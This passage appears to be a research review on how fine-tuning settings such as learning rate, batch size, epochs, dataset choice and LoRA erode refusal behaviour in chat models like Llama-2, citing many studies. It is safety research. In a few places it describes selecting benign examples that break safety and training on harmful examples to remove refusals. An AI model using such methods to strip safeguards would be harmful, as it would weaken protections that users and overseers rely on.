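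Further evidence about step size comes from gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length. When Kim and colleagues added clipping to their standard training of Llama-2 on Dolly, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 15.96% to 9.62%. AdamW already evens out the size of the gradients, so clipping mostly affects unusual batches whose gradients are much larger than recent ones. A few such batches may cause a disproportionate share of the safety loss, and a larger batch size would dilute their effect. But the clipped model also scored lower on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (73.3% against 80.5%), so some of the improvement may come from the model refusing more readily.

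### More detailed curves from selected examples

Two learning rates are too few to show the shape of the trend. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (May 2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of settings, but on unusual data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 harmless Dolly examples selected for their strong effect on safety. Their standard run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 20 and five epochs, or only 25 steps.

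The evaluation used the 330 requests of Qi and colleagues, now known as HEx-PHI, and averaged the scores on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The original model scored 1.18. It scored 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 3.71 after training on the selected ones. A developer is unlikely to collect a dataset like the selected one by chance, so the results are more informative about the shape of the curve than about its height.

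Harmfulness rose with the learning rate, then leveled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Guan and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate could be a simple and effective protection. Harmfulness may have leveled off only because the model was already refusing few harmful requests. When they trained the same model on openly harmful examples, its average harmfulness score was 3.55, about the same as with the selected harmless ones.

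Harmfulness may not plateau at the same learning rate when the fine-tuning data is ordinary. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the average harmfulness score ranged from 2.52 to 3.28 depending on the batch size, so it could still have risen.

The batch-size curve has a different shape. Guan and colleagues tried batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and harmfulness tended to peak between 10 and 20. The decline above the peak agrees with the Alpaca results, where harm fell as the batch size grew from 16 to 64. But the lower harmfulness below the peak conflicts with the simple rule that smaller batches do more damage. Over five epochs, a batch size of 2 gives 250 steps and a batch size of 20 gives 25, yet the model trained for 250 steps was less harmful.

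Overfitting could explain why scores decline at very small batch sizes. After 250 steps on 100 examples, a model may have memorized them and become worse at answering anything else, including harmful requests. The judge gives its highest score only to answers that fully carry out the request, so a less capable model scores lower even if it no longer refuses. In that case, the lower scores would not mean the model is safer.

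Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. Guan and colleagues mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples and trained for one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves much less opportunity to memorize. Smaller batches again produced substantially more harm. The researchers warn that developers with limited computing resources may face a higher risk, because small graphics cards lead them to use small batches.

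### Warm-up and decay

Many training runs vary the learning rate from step to step. They often begin with a warm-up, in which it rises from a low value to its target. Chen, Wen and colleagues, in *A Better Start*, give the most common form, which is linear:

ηₜ = η_init + (η_target − η_init) · t / T_warm

Here t is the current step and T_warm is the length of the warm-up. One reason for a warm-up is that AdamW's estimate of the typical gradient size is unreliable at the start, when it is based on only a few gradients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual length as 3 to 10% of a fine-tuning run, or about 50 to 200 steps. A run as short as the 25 steps above would end before even a 50-step warm-up was complete.

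After the warm-up, the learning rate may stay constant for a while and then decay. A common choice is cosine decay, which lowers it along half a cosine wave:

ηₜ = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · [1 + cos(π (t − T_warm) / (T − T_warm))]

where T is the total number of steps. The two phases affect the total travel very differently. In a run of 391 steps at an otherwise constant rate, a linear warm-up from zero over the first 10% of steps lowers the maximum distance by about 5%. Cosine decay to zero after a short warm-up roughly halves it. If total travel causes the damage, decay should therefore protect refusals much better than warm-up. Warm-up would have a large effect only if the first few steps were especially harmful.

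*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a fine-tuning method that limits how far the model's answers can move from those of the aligned original. The two models are identical at the start, so the limit has no effect and the first updates are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Because these updates could already break the alignment, the method warms up the learning rate over the first 10 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, so a warm-up would only delay the full-sized steps.

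Warm-up can greatly improve how well a model learns its task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, at a target learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Its accuracy on a test with three possible answers rose from 35.5%, which is close to guessing, to 84.4% when they added warm-up. They attribute the benefit to a "safety basin", a region around the original weights where a model behaves reliably. But they measured only task performance, and RoBERTa is not a chat model that refuses requests, so their results are not evidence about safety loss.

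### What shape of curve fits the results?

The original model can serve as a data point at a learning rate of zero, which would leave it unchanged. In the Alpaca runs with a batch size of 128, the harmfulness rate rises from 0.3% at zero to 16.1% at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 34.2% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is 7.9 percentage points per 10⁻⁵ in the lower interval and 6.1 in the upper one. With a batch size of 16, the rate rises by 11.7 and 7.6 points per 10⁻⁵, and the other two batch sizes also show a slower rise in the upper interval. Together with the plateau that Guan and colleagues found, this suggests that harmfulness rises quickly at first and then levels off as the learning rate increases.

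An S-shaped curve would fit the same points. Harmfulness might stay near zero up to a learning rate of, say, 10⁻⁵, climb steeply before 2 × 10⁻⁵ and flatten later. If the curve instead climbs from the start, lowering the learning rate always preserves more refusals, but no useful rate preserves them all. If it is S-shaped, a developer can choose a rate at which the model learns with almost no loss of safety. Qi and colleagues tested no learning rates between zero and 2 × 10⁻⁵, where the two curves differ most.

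The position of the curve also depends on the model and the data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 0% to more than 52%, even though the examples were chosen because their gradients conflicted least with the model's alignment. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, 100 random examples barely changed the average score. Taraghi and colleagues compared several kinds of adapter and found no clear effect of learning rate.

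The effect of a given learning rate also depends on the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama-2-7B-Chat but 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a model of similar size. A developer can't assume that a learning rate that worked for Llama-2 will be conservative for another model.

The results support raising the batch size from 16 to 64 if the learning rate stays the same, but show no further gain at 128. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size to make up for the smaller number of steps. In the Alpaca runs, raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ would have more than cancelled the benefit, since the largest batch at the higher rate did more damage to safety than the smallest batch at the lower rate.

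## Do more epochs or more training examples make the loss worse?

A developer who lowers the learning rate usually has to train longer to reach the same task performance. If each extra epoch weakened the model's refusals a little more, the longer training could cancel the benefit of the lower rate. Two early studies of Llama-2-7b-Chat had conflicting results on whether this happens.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for one, three and five epochs and kept the other settings fixed. For Llama-2, the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size was 128. The table shows the harmfulness rate on their 330 requests.

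| Model | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |

Nearly all the damage came in the first epoch, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even improved afterwards.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained the same Llama-2 model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K for up to six epochs. They chose the learning rate, 10⁻⁴, and the number of epochs for the best mathematics results. Accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) both generally rose during training. After six epochs, accuracy had gone from 20.3% to 33.4% and the ASR from 2.75% to 11.00%, averaged over three seeds. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so this ASR is a similar measure to the harmfulness rate in the table.

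Their test prompts were different, though. Lyu and colleagues had noticed that some fine-tuned models did well on AdvBench but still answered many harmful requests of certain kinds. So they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 direct requests from four categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail. The 11.00% comes from DirectHarm4. On AdvBench, the same models rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%, so a researcher using only AdvBench would have concluded that six epochs of training on mathematics did no harm.

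### Could chance explain the disagreement?

Between the first and fifth epochs, Llama-2's fully harmful answers in the Alpaca test fell from 53 to 43 out of 330, a drop of 3.1 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the choice of prompts could easily explain it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fully harmful answers fell from 105 to 76, a drop of 8.8 points. That is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap this large in about one comparison out of 90.

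The Alpaca test could have missed a small rise for Llama-2. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 2.3, which allows for an increase of about half a point per epoch. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole interval lies below zero. But these intervals cover only the choice of prompts, not variation across seeds, because Qi and colleagues give one result for each number of epochs. The safest reading is that four more epochs of Alpaca caused no second large loss of safety, though they may have repaired some of the first.

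Lyu and colleagues measured a rise on DirectHarm4 of about 4.7 standard errors, and the three seeds differed little. That rise is measured from the original model to the end of training, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came after the first epoch. The general upward trend they describe over epochs one to six does bear on this, but it is weaker evidence.

Both results could also be right, because the two training runs had little in common apart from the model. The learning rate was five times as high on GSM8K as on Alpaca, and the model kept getting better at mathematics with more epochs. The model had less to learn from Alpaca, and when Lyu and colleagues repeated the Alpaca training, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, didn't improve.

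### What newer models show

When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models for five epochs, harmfulness generally rose over the first two epochs and then fell. For the two 8B models, it ended close to where it began. Qwen-3-4B, which started unusually harmful, ended safer than it began. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended more harmful on average.

The next table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful for the two tasks with full written solutions. It leaves out the single-word tasks, where incoherent answers can look harmful. Each figure after training comes from the saved model with the best task accuracy, usually the one from the last epoch.

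| Model | Before | After GSM8K | After Science10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Every model except Qwen-3-4B finished within two points of its original rate, although all had learned a good deal. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.9% to 68.5%.

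Lyu and colleagues also trained on GSM8K and saw harm grow with training. In the newer study, Llama-3.1-8B became less harmful over the epochs on the same mathematics problems, so the dataset can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different models, test prompts and judges, and probably different learning rate schedules.

*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found a third pattern, in which one epoch had a large effect on some models, but training for three epochs instead of one usually changed the results on English prompts very little. The study fine-tuned six small models with LoRA on 1,000 harmless examples modeled on Dolly, in nine languages, with three seeds for each combination and the learning rate held constant at 5 × 10⁻⁵. After one epoch of training in English, Gemma-3-1B complied with 65.5% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, up from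 30.2%.

When the researchers tested the models in the language of the training data, three epochs sometimes gave lower compliance than one. They also tried five epochs in a few settings, and compliance often dropped to zero. Those models more likely lost the ability to answer than became careful, since some of the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts are borderline and the original models complied with a good share of the set. The researchers also suspect a collapse in capability.

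### Why harm might level off or fall

The simplest explanation is that most of the damage happens early. One epoch of Alpaca at a batch size of 128 already takes 391 update steps, so any refusals the model loses could be gone well before the first epoch ends. The multilingual results fit this explanation, since the second and third epochs added little damage even though the learning rate stayed constant. Qi and colleagues also found that the number of epochs made little difference when they trained on openly harmful examples. However, early damage only explains why harm stops rising, not why it would fall.

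Qi and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason, which could also explain the lower harm at very small batch sizes. After five passes through the same examples, a model may answer harmful requests too poorly to get the judge's top score.

One way to check whether overfitting is the cause is to test the models on harmless requests, since overfitting should make them less helpful with those too. The multilingual study ran this test after one epoch. Qwen3-0.6B complied less with both harmful and harmless prompts, so its apparent gain in safety was probably a loss of ability. Gemma-3-1B answered harmless prompts about as often as before, while its compliance with harmful ones more than doubled.

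Overfitting explains the results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues less well. Accuracy on held-out questions generally kept rising while harmfulness fell, and models that had only memorized their training examples would not improve on new ones. However, the models may have improved at mathematics while getting worse at writing everything else.

Kim and colleagues suggest another explanation, that longer training at a low learning rate lets a model settle in a region where it is both useful and safe. When they trained Llama-2 on Dolly for longer at a reduced learning rate, the ASR fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, with a similar or better MT-Bench score. If they tested on their usual 520 AdvBench prompts, the fall is about 3.5 standard errors. But the starting figure is close to the 15.96% of their standard run, so part of the fall may come from the lower learning rate rather than the extra epochs.

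Kim and colleagues use this result to reconcile their findings with the flat results on Alpaca. They argue that at a high learning rate, such as 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model goes astray early and stays there, so additional epochs made no difference. But Qi and colleagues ran their epoch test on Llama-2 at 2 × 10⁻⁵, Kim and colleagues' own default rate, so a high learning rate can't explain those results. The batch size might, since it was 128 in one study and 16 in the other.

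A decaying learning rate could produce the same settling effect, and this may explain the rise and fall in the newer Llama and Qwen models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a linear schedule with a warm-up over the first 5% of training. If the schedule ended at zero, as linear schedules usually do, the learning rate was high in the early epochs and tiny in the last one:

| Epoch | Share of the maximum distance (sum of learning rates over all steps) |
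|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Harm rose during the first two epochs, which account for 62% of the distance the weights could travel. In the later epochs the steps shrink, and the random part of the earlier movement may average out. If that random part caused some of the damage to refusals, refusals could partly recover. The multilingual models, which trained at a constant learning rate, showed no comparable recovery on English prompts between one and three epochs. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the amount of data also differed. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the mechanism behind the recovery is not yet clear.

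A model saved after the second of five epochs might behave quite differently from one trained for only two epochs, because of the learning rate schedule. The first has just come through the period of large steps, while the second has finished its schedule, with the learning rate back near zero.

### Steps are not the whole story

The epoch results also help answer whether small batches do more damage because they mean more steps, which the learning-rate and batch-size runs on Alpaca left open. At the same learning rate, five epochs at a batch size of 128 (1,953 steps) gave a harmfulness rate of 13.0%, while one epoch at a batch size of 32 (1,563 steps) gave 20.6%. The run with more steps was less harmful by about 2.6 standard errors.

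The number of steps alone therefore can't explain the harm from small batches. Their noisier gradients may matter. Repeating the same examples may also lower measured harm through overfitting, which would make the five-epoch model look safer than it is. These are again single results, so a few more runs with different seeds could weaken the comparison.

### New examples or more repetition?

Adding examples or epochs lengthens training, but only added examples bring new text. Doubling the dataset while keeping the number of epochs fixed doubles the number of training steps. If the number of epochs is also halved, the number of steps stays the same and each example is repeated half as often. Most published experiments keep the number of epochs fixed when they add data, so they mix the effect of more data with the effect of more training.

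Guan and colleagues varied the number of harmless Dolly examples that they had picked for their strong effect on safety. Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and fell when they added more. At their standard settings, a larger set also means more training steps, so longer training went with less harm here. The selection may explain this, because a larger set has to include lower-ranked examples, whose weaker effect dilutes that of the top-ranked ones. The result shows that which examples a model is trained on can matter more than how many, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a developer's dataset grows without such selection.

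With ordinary Dolly data, by contrast, training on more examples apparently did more damage. Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 random examples, which raised its average harmfulness score by only 0.03 on the scale from 1 to 5. Qi and colleagues trained it on all 14,624 examples, which raised the score by 0.56, from 1.05 to 1.61, despite a lower learning rate. However, training on the full dataset also took 114 steps rather than 25, and the batch sizes differed.

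No single size is safe for every model, as Gemma-3-1B shows. It lost much of its safety behavior after one pass through 1,000 examples.

Lyu and colleagues varied the amount of fresh data for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning it on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 problems from Orca-Math, a large collection of math word problems. They kept the batch size and learning rate setting the same, and used the runs to compare ways of prompting the model, not to estimate the effect of dataset size.

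### The ORCA result

Kim and colleagues provide the most reassuring evidence on dataset size. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on samples of 15,000 and 50,000 examples from ORCA, a Microsoft dataset of instructions with detailed answers, and the model lost almost none of its refusals on AdvBench in either case. Both samples drew equally from ORCA's 15 categories.

To look for an explanation in the data, Kim and colleagues measured how similar each dataset was to a public set of safety examples. They used centered kernel alignment, which compares how a model represents two sets of data and gives 1 for a perfect match. ORCA scored highest at 0.013, followed by Alpaca at 0.005 and Dolly at 0.002. Even ORCA's score is tiny, and the researchers concede that similarity alone is unlikely to explain the result.

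Other tests cast doubt on ORCA's good results. In a single run, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on OpenOrca, a similarly built public dataset. The ASR on AdvBench rose only from 0.19% to 2.12%, which broadly agrees with Kim and colleagues. On DirectHarm4 it rose from 2.75% to 36.25%, or from 11 to 145 harmful answers out of 400, so almost none of the damage showed up on AdvBench.

That also limits what we can conclude about dataset size from the ORCA result. The test detected almost no failures at either 15,000 or 50,000 examples, so we can't tell whether the larger dataset did more harm. A comparison on DirectHarm4 might have shown a clear difference or none.

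### A formula for forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, tried to find a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, that predicts how much a model forgets based on the length of training and the number of parameters trained. He fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, once on OpenOrca and once on news articles from September 2023, which were too recent for the model to have seen.

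To measure forgetting, he gave the original and fine-tuned models the same Wikipedia text and calculated F, the fine-tuned model's average loss on the tokens the original model predicted. F is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the original model never gives its own predictions a probability of 100%.

With P for the number of trained parameters and N for the number of update steps, and with some of his constants combined, the formula is

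F(P, N) = C − K · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are constants fitted separately for each dataset. As N grows, b/N shrinks, so less is subtracted from C and forgetting rises, but by less with each additional step. Forgetting rises with P in the same way.

For OpenOrca, the fitted exponents were α ≈ 0.035, β ≈ 0.147 and ρ ≈ 7.7. Doubling the number of steps shrinks the steps term by about 10%, while doubling the trained parameters shrinks the parameter term by only about 2%. Doubling the steps therefore has a larger effect than doubling the parameters, unless the parameter term is much larger than the steps term. The news data gave similar exponents (0.046, 0.104 and 7.6). The formula explains 96% of the variance for OpenOrca and 98% for news.

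An even simpler relation did almost as well. If L is the loss on the fine-tuning data, then

F ≈ s − c · L

with c about 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for news. On OpenOrca, every 0.1 that training takes off the loss adds about 0.17 to forgetting, whatever the rank. Kalajdzievski concludes that a developer can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or by training fewer parameters, because either choice reduces forgetting only to the extent that the model learns less.

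He also checked whether fine-tuning had reduced refusals, by reading the models' answers to 50 random AdvBench prompts. The original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16, even though both fine-tuned models used the smallest adapter, which had shown the least forgetting. Neither fine-tuned model refused a prompt that the original had answered, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, even with only 50 prompts (sign test, p ≈ 0.008 for news and 0.00003 for OpenOrca).

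Before fine-tuning, however, Llama-2-7b-Chat refused only 64% of AdvBench prompts here, while other researchers find that it refuses nearly all of them. A different prompt format or a stricter definition of refusal could explain the gap, and either would make these numbers hard to compare with those of other studies. Even so, OpenOrca's poor result is another reason to doubt that this kind of data is safe.

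### How far does the formula apply to refusals?

The formula describes how the model's predictions on Wikipedia text change, and refusals may not follow the same curve. In Kalajdzievski's own tests, training on news damaged the model's answers to science questions more than training on OpenOrca did, but OpenOrca did more damage to its refusals, so one general measure of forgetting can't capture both effects.

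Kalajdzievski also trained for only 260 steps at a batch size of 32 and left out the first 50. Every step used new examples, so steps and examples always increased together and the model never saw a second epoch. The five-epoch Alpaca run is more than seven times as long. Applying the formula to that run would be guesswork, especially since Kalajdzievski limits it to training that stops before overfitting sets in.

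Later work has not filled this gap. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) covers full fine-tuning on data from a single domain and leaves adapters to future research. For refusals, the best later evidence is the epoch-by-epoch results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, which conflict with the formula, where forgetting can slow as steps accumulate but never reverse.

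The two approaches also lead to different conclusions about early stopping. If a model forgets its refusals as it learns the task, stopping early preserves more refusals but gives up some task performance. Lyu and colleagues saw roughly this tradeoff on GSM8K. In the newer models, harmfulness was often highest after one or two epochs, when accuracy was still below its best, so stopping then could leave a model both more harmful and less accurate than training it for longer. A developer can't know in advance which pattern a new model and dataset will follow, so they have to run the safety test on several checkpoints.

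### Which combinations have researchers tested?

Together, the studies above tested one to six epochs on more than ten models and multiple datasets. Kalajdzievski varied the number of training steps together with the number of trained parameters, but only within a single epoch.

The advice to train slowly depends most on the combined effect of epochs and learning rate, but there is much less evidence for this effect. Of the studies here, only Kim and colleagues address it directly, and their evidence is one drop in ASR on one dataset. Their other comparisons changed both settings at once, so they can't separate the two. Vishnubhotla and colleagues and the multilingual study each used a single learning rate.

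None of these studies varied dataset size and learning rate together on ordinary data, or held the number of steps fixed while replacing new examples with repeated ones. With Dolly, a researcher could compare one pass through all 14,624 examples with four passes through a random quarter of them. Both take 914 steps at a batch size of 16. If four passes left the model less harmful than one pass but also less able to answer harmless questions, overfitting would be the likely reason. If the model could still answer them, repetition itself would look fairly safe.

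## Is low-rank adaptation safer than full fine-tuning?

The learning-rate and batch-size results for Alpaca come from full fine-tuning, while most of the epoch-by-epoch results for newer models come from LoRA. Combining these results requires knowing how the two methods compare. Many developers use LoRA because they lack the memory for full fine-tuning, and they may hope it also preserves the model's refusals.

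LoRA might be safer than full fine-tuning because it can change each weight matrix along only a few directions, which seems to leave less room for unwanted change. But a few directions may be enough to weaken refusals.

### LoRA against careful full fine-tuning

The result most favorable to LoRA comes from Kim and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly using LoRA, full fine-tuning with their default settings, and full fine-tuning with their best-tuned settings. They tested all three models on several sets of prompts, including WildJailbreak and TruthfulQA. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that are disguised, for example as role-play, and harmless prompts that look similar. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

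| Test | Default full | Tuned full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 15.96% | 4.62% | 3.72% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 57.50% | 48.85% | 44.40% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 80.48% | 74.76% | 73.33% |
| TruthfulQA score | 32.58 | 37.22 | 42.78 |

On AdvBench, LoRA preserved refusals far better than full fine-tuning with default settings, but only about as well as full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate and batch size. LoRA's advantage over the tuned run was 0.9 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 1.2 points). The LoRA figure of 3.72% may also be a misprint of 3.27%, since 17 of 520 answers would give 3.27% and no whole number of answers gives 3.72%.

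The LoRA model may be safer partly because it is more cautious with all prompts, including harmless ones. It answered 7 points fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts than the default model. If there were 210 of these prompts, which would fit the percentages, the drop would be about 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. Harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell by more, about 13 points, so general caution probably doesn't explain the whole result.

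Kim and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to smaller weight changes and say it explicitly constrains the size of updates. But standard LoRA constrains only their rank, so if the updates were small here, the learning rate and length of training kept them small.

They don't report the rank or the learning rate of the LoRA run. The general learning rate in their experiments was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. If they used it here too, the adapter may have learned little from Dolly. The TruthfulQA scores are consistent with this, since the only method that scored higher than LoRA works by keeping the weights close to the original ones. The comparison doesn't include the loss on held-out Dolly examples, which would show whether the LoRA model had learned its task.

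### Three adapters on Alpaca

Qi and colleagues got the opposite result on Alpaca. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch with LoRA and two other PEFT methods, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter, using the officially recommended settings for each. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors that the attention layers process alongside the user's text. LLaMA-Adapter does something similar in the upper layers, with a gate that starts closed. Neither of these two methods changes the original weight matrices.

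In their comparison, all three adapters produced more harmful models than full fine-tuning did. But full fine-tuning used a batch size of 128 and the adapters used 16, so the table also includes the two full fine-tuning runs with a batch size of 16 from their test of learning rates and batch sizes.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Average score (1–5) | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
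| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 1.05 | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 1.79 | 16.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 2.18 | 23.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 3.28 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 16 | 2.18 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 10⁻² | 16 | 2.38 | 26.4% |
| Prefix tuning | 10⁻² | 16 | 2.20 | 24.8% |

Batch size accounts for 7.5 of the 9.1 points that separated LoRA from full fine-tuning in the original comparison. With equal batch sizes, LoRA gave 83 fully harmful answers out of 330, full fine-tuning gave 78, and their average scores were identical. The appendix is therefore poor evidence that adapters do more damage than full fine-tuning.

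The learning rates still differ, though, because LoRA used 10⁻⁴, five times the recommended rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA produced roughly half as many harmful answers as full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁵, even though its learning rate was twice as high. Whether LoRA looks safer or no different depends on which learning rate one considers fair for full fine-tuning.

Leaving the original weights unchanged isn't enough to preserve safety behavior. Prefix tuning changes none of them, but the model still loses about as many refusals as it does with LoRA.

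### How much safety do LoRA models lose?

Newer models lose refusals under LoRA as well. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch size of 16. For comparison with the safer adapter they were developing, they tested LoRA, DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the largest components of the original matrix. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful on 30% of the AdvBench prompts, with adapters of rank 16.

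| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 47.8% |
| LoRA | 23.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| DoRA | 23.7% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 64.5% |
| PiSSA | 31.7% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 83.3% |

Every adapter made every model more harmful. The study did not include full fine-tuning. The nearest figure is the 18.46% that Kim and colleagues measured after full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, also with a batch size of 16. They used keyword matching on all 520 prompts, so we can say only that the losses were of a similar size.

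When Li and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 commonsense questions using LoRA at rank 16, its harmful rate was 7.8%, a third of the rate after training on Alpaca. Training data can therefore matter more than whether a developer uses an adapter.

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with LoRA on 22 harmless datasets to test a method that screens prompts before a fine-tuned model answers them. Every run used rank 16, three epochs, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and an effective batch size of 16. Across the 12 datasets in their main results, the average rate of harmful responses rose from under 5% to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the safety benchmark.

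Seven of the 12 datasets are multiple-choice, true-or-false or classification tasks, where a judge may misread very short answers as harmful. But some of the worst results came from training on ordinary instructions with free-text answers. Here are the harmful rates on AdvBench for five of the datasets:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
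| News classification | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Dolly | 64.0% | 24.0% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 85.6% | 70.2% |

The Alpaca figures resemble the 11.7% that Li and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B with similar settings. The Dolly results vary widely. After LoRA training on Dolly, one model gave harmful answers to 3.7% of the AdvBench prompts, another to 24% and a third to 64%. Kim and colleagues reported the 3.7% figure, but they used a different model, a different judge and probably different training settings, so their result can't support a general claim that LoRA keeps safety loss small.

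### Why a low rank may not protect refusals

The evidence suggests that a LoRA adapter can weaken refusals even when it is restricted to 16 directions per matrix. Aliev and colleagues cite earlier work that located safety behavior in low-rank parts of the weights. If refusals depend on only a few directions, the adapter has enough capacity to disturb them.

Li and colleagues looked for this kind of disturbance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained linear classifiers on the original model's internal features to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe replies. When they applied the same classifiers to LoRA-trained models, accuracy dropped by more than 10% in each layer. Fine-tuning had changed the features that distinguish these cases, and the researchers think this is why the model no longer reliably refuses.

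They also offer a mathematical argument for why harmless data can cause this. Write X for a layer's input features on harmless training prompts, ΔW for the change to its weight matrix W, and Y for its output:

Y = (W + ΔW) · X

If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to Y, the gradient with respect to ΔW is GXᵀ. Now let W_S be the part of the weights that responds most strongly to harmful prompts. Its overlap with the gradient is

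W_S · (GXᵀ)ᵀ = (W_S · X) · Gᵀ

The overlap would be zero if harmless prompts never activated W_S, because W_S · X would then be zero. Li and colleagues assume that harmless prompts do activate W_S, and cite other researchers' experiments as support. They show that if the size of W_S · X exceeds some number γ, the size of the overlap is greater than γ times the smallest singular value of G. Training on harmless text then also changes the weights that matter for refusals.

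That lower bound may be very weak, since the smallest singular value of a gradient matrix can be close to zero. The argument also doesn't depend on rank, which is a larger problem for the comparison. The gradient with respect to ΔW has the same form whether ΔW is a free matrix or the product of two thin ones. The argument therefore explains how LoRA can damage safety, but gives no reason to expect more or less damage from full fine-tuning.

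Training on openly harmful data gives a rough idea of the most damage each method can do. With the most effective settings Qi and colleagues found, the harmfulness rate was 80.0% for full fine-tuning and 80.6% for LoRA. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five newer models on harmful examples, apparently with LoRA, since their method obtains the original model's predictions by switching LoRA off. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate from below 9% to about 97% in every model, although the training examples came from the same dataset as the test. These results show that a low-rank change can remove most refusals, but they don't predict what harmless data will do.

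### Equal learning rates do not mean equal steps

To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, a researcher might train both at the same learning rate. This sounds fair but gives LoRA much smaller steps. As training starts, B is zero, and so is the gradient for A, which is proportional to B. Only B changes in the first update, and AdamW moves each of its entries by about η. The resulting change to one entry of the combined matrix W′ is

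(α/r) · Σₖ (±η) · Aₖⱼ

where the sum has r terms. If the entries of A have a typical size σ and the signs are mixed, the total is about

α · σ · η / √r

Aliev and colleagues used a scaling of α = 32 and a rank of r = 16. With these settings, if the entries of A start at around 0.01, a typical value for a layer with 4,096 inputs, the first update moves each entry of W′ by about 0.08η. Full fine-tuning moves it by about η, roughly 12 times as far.

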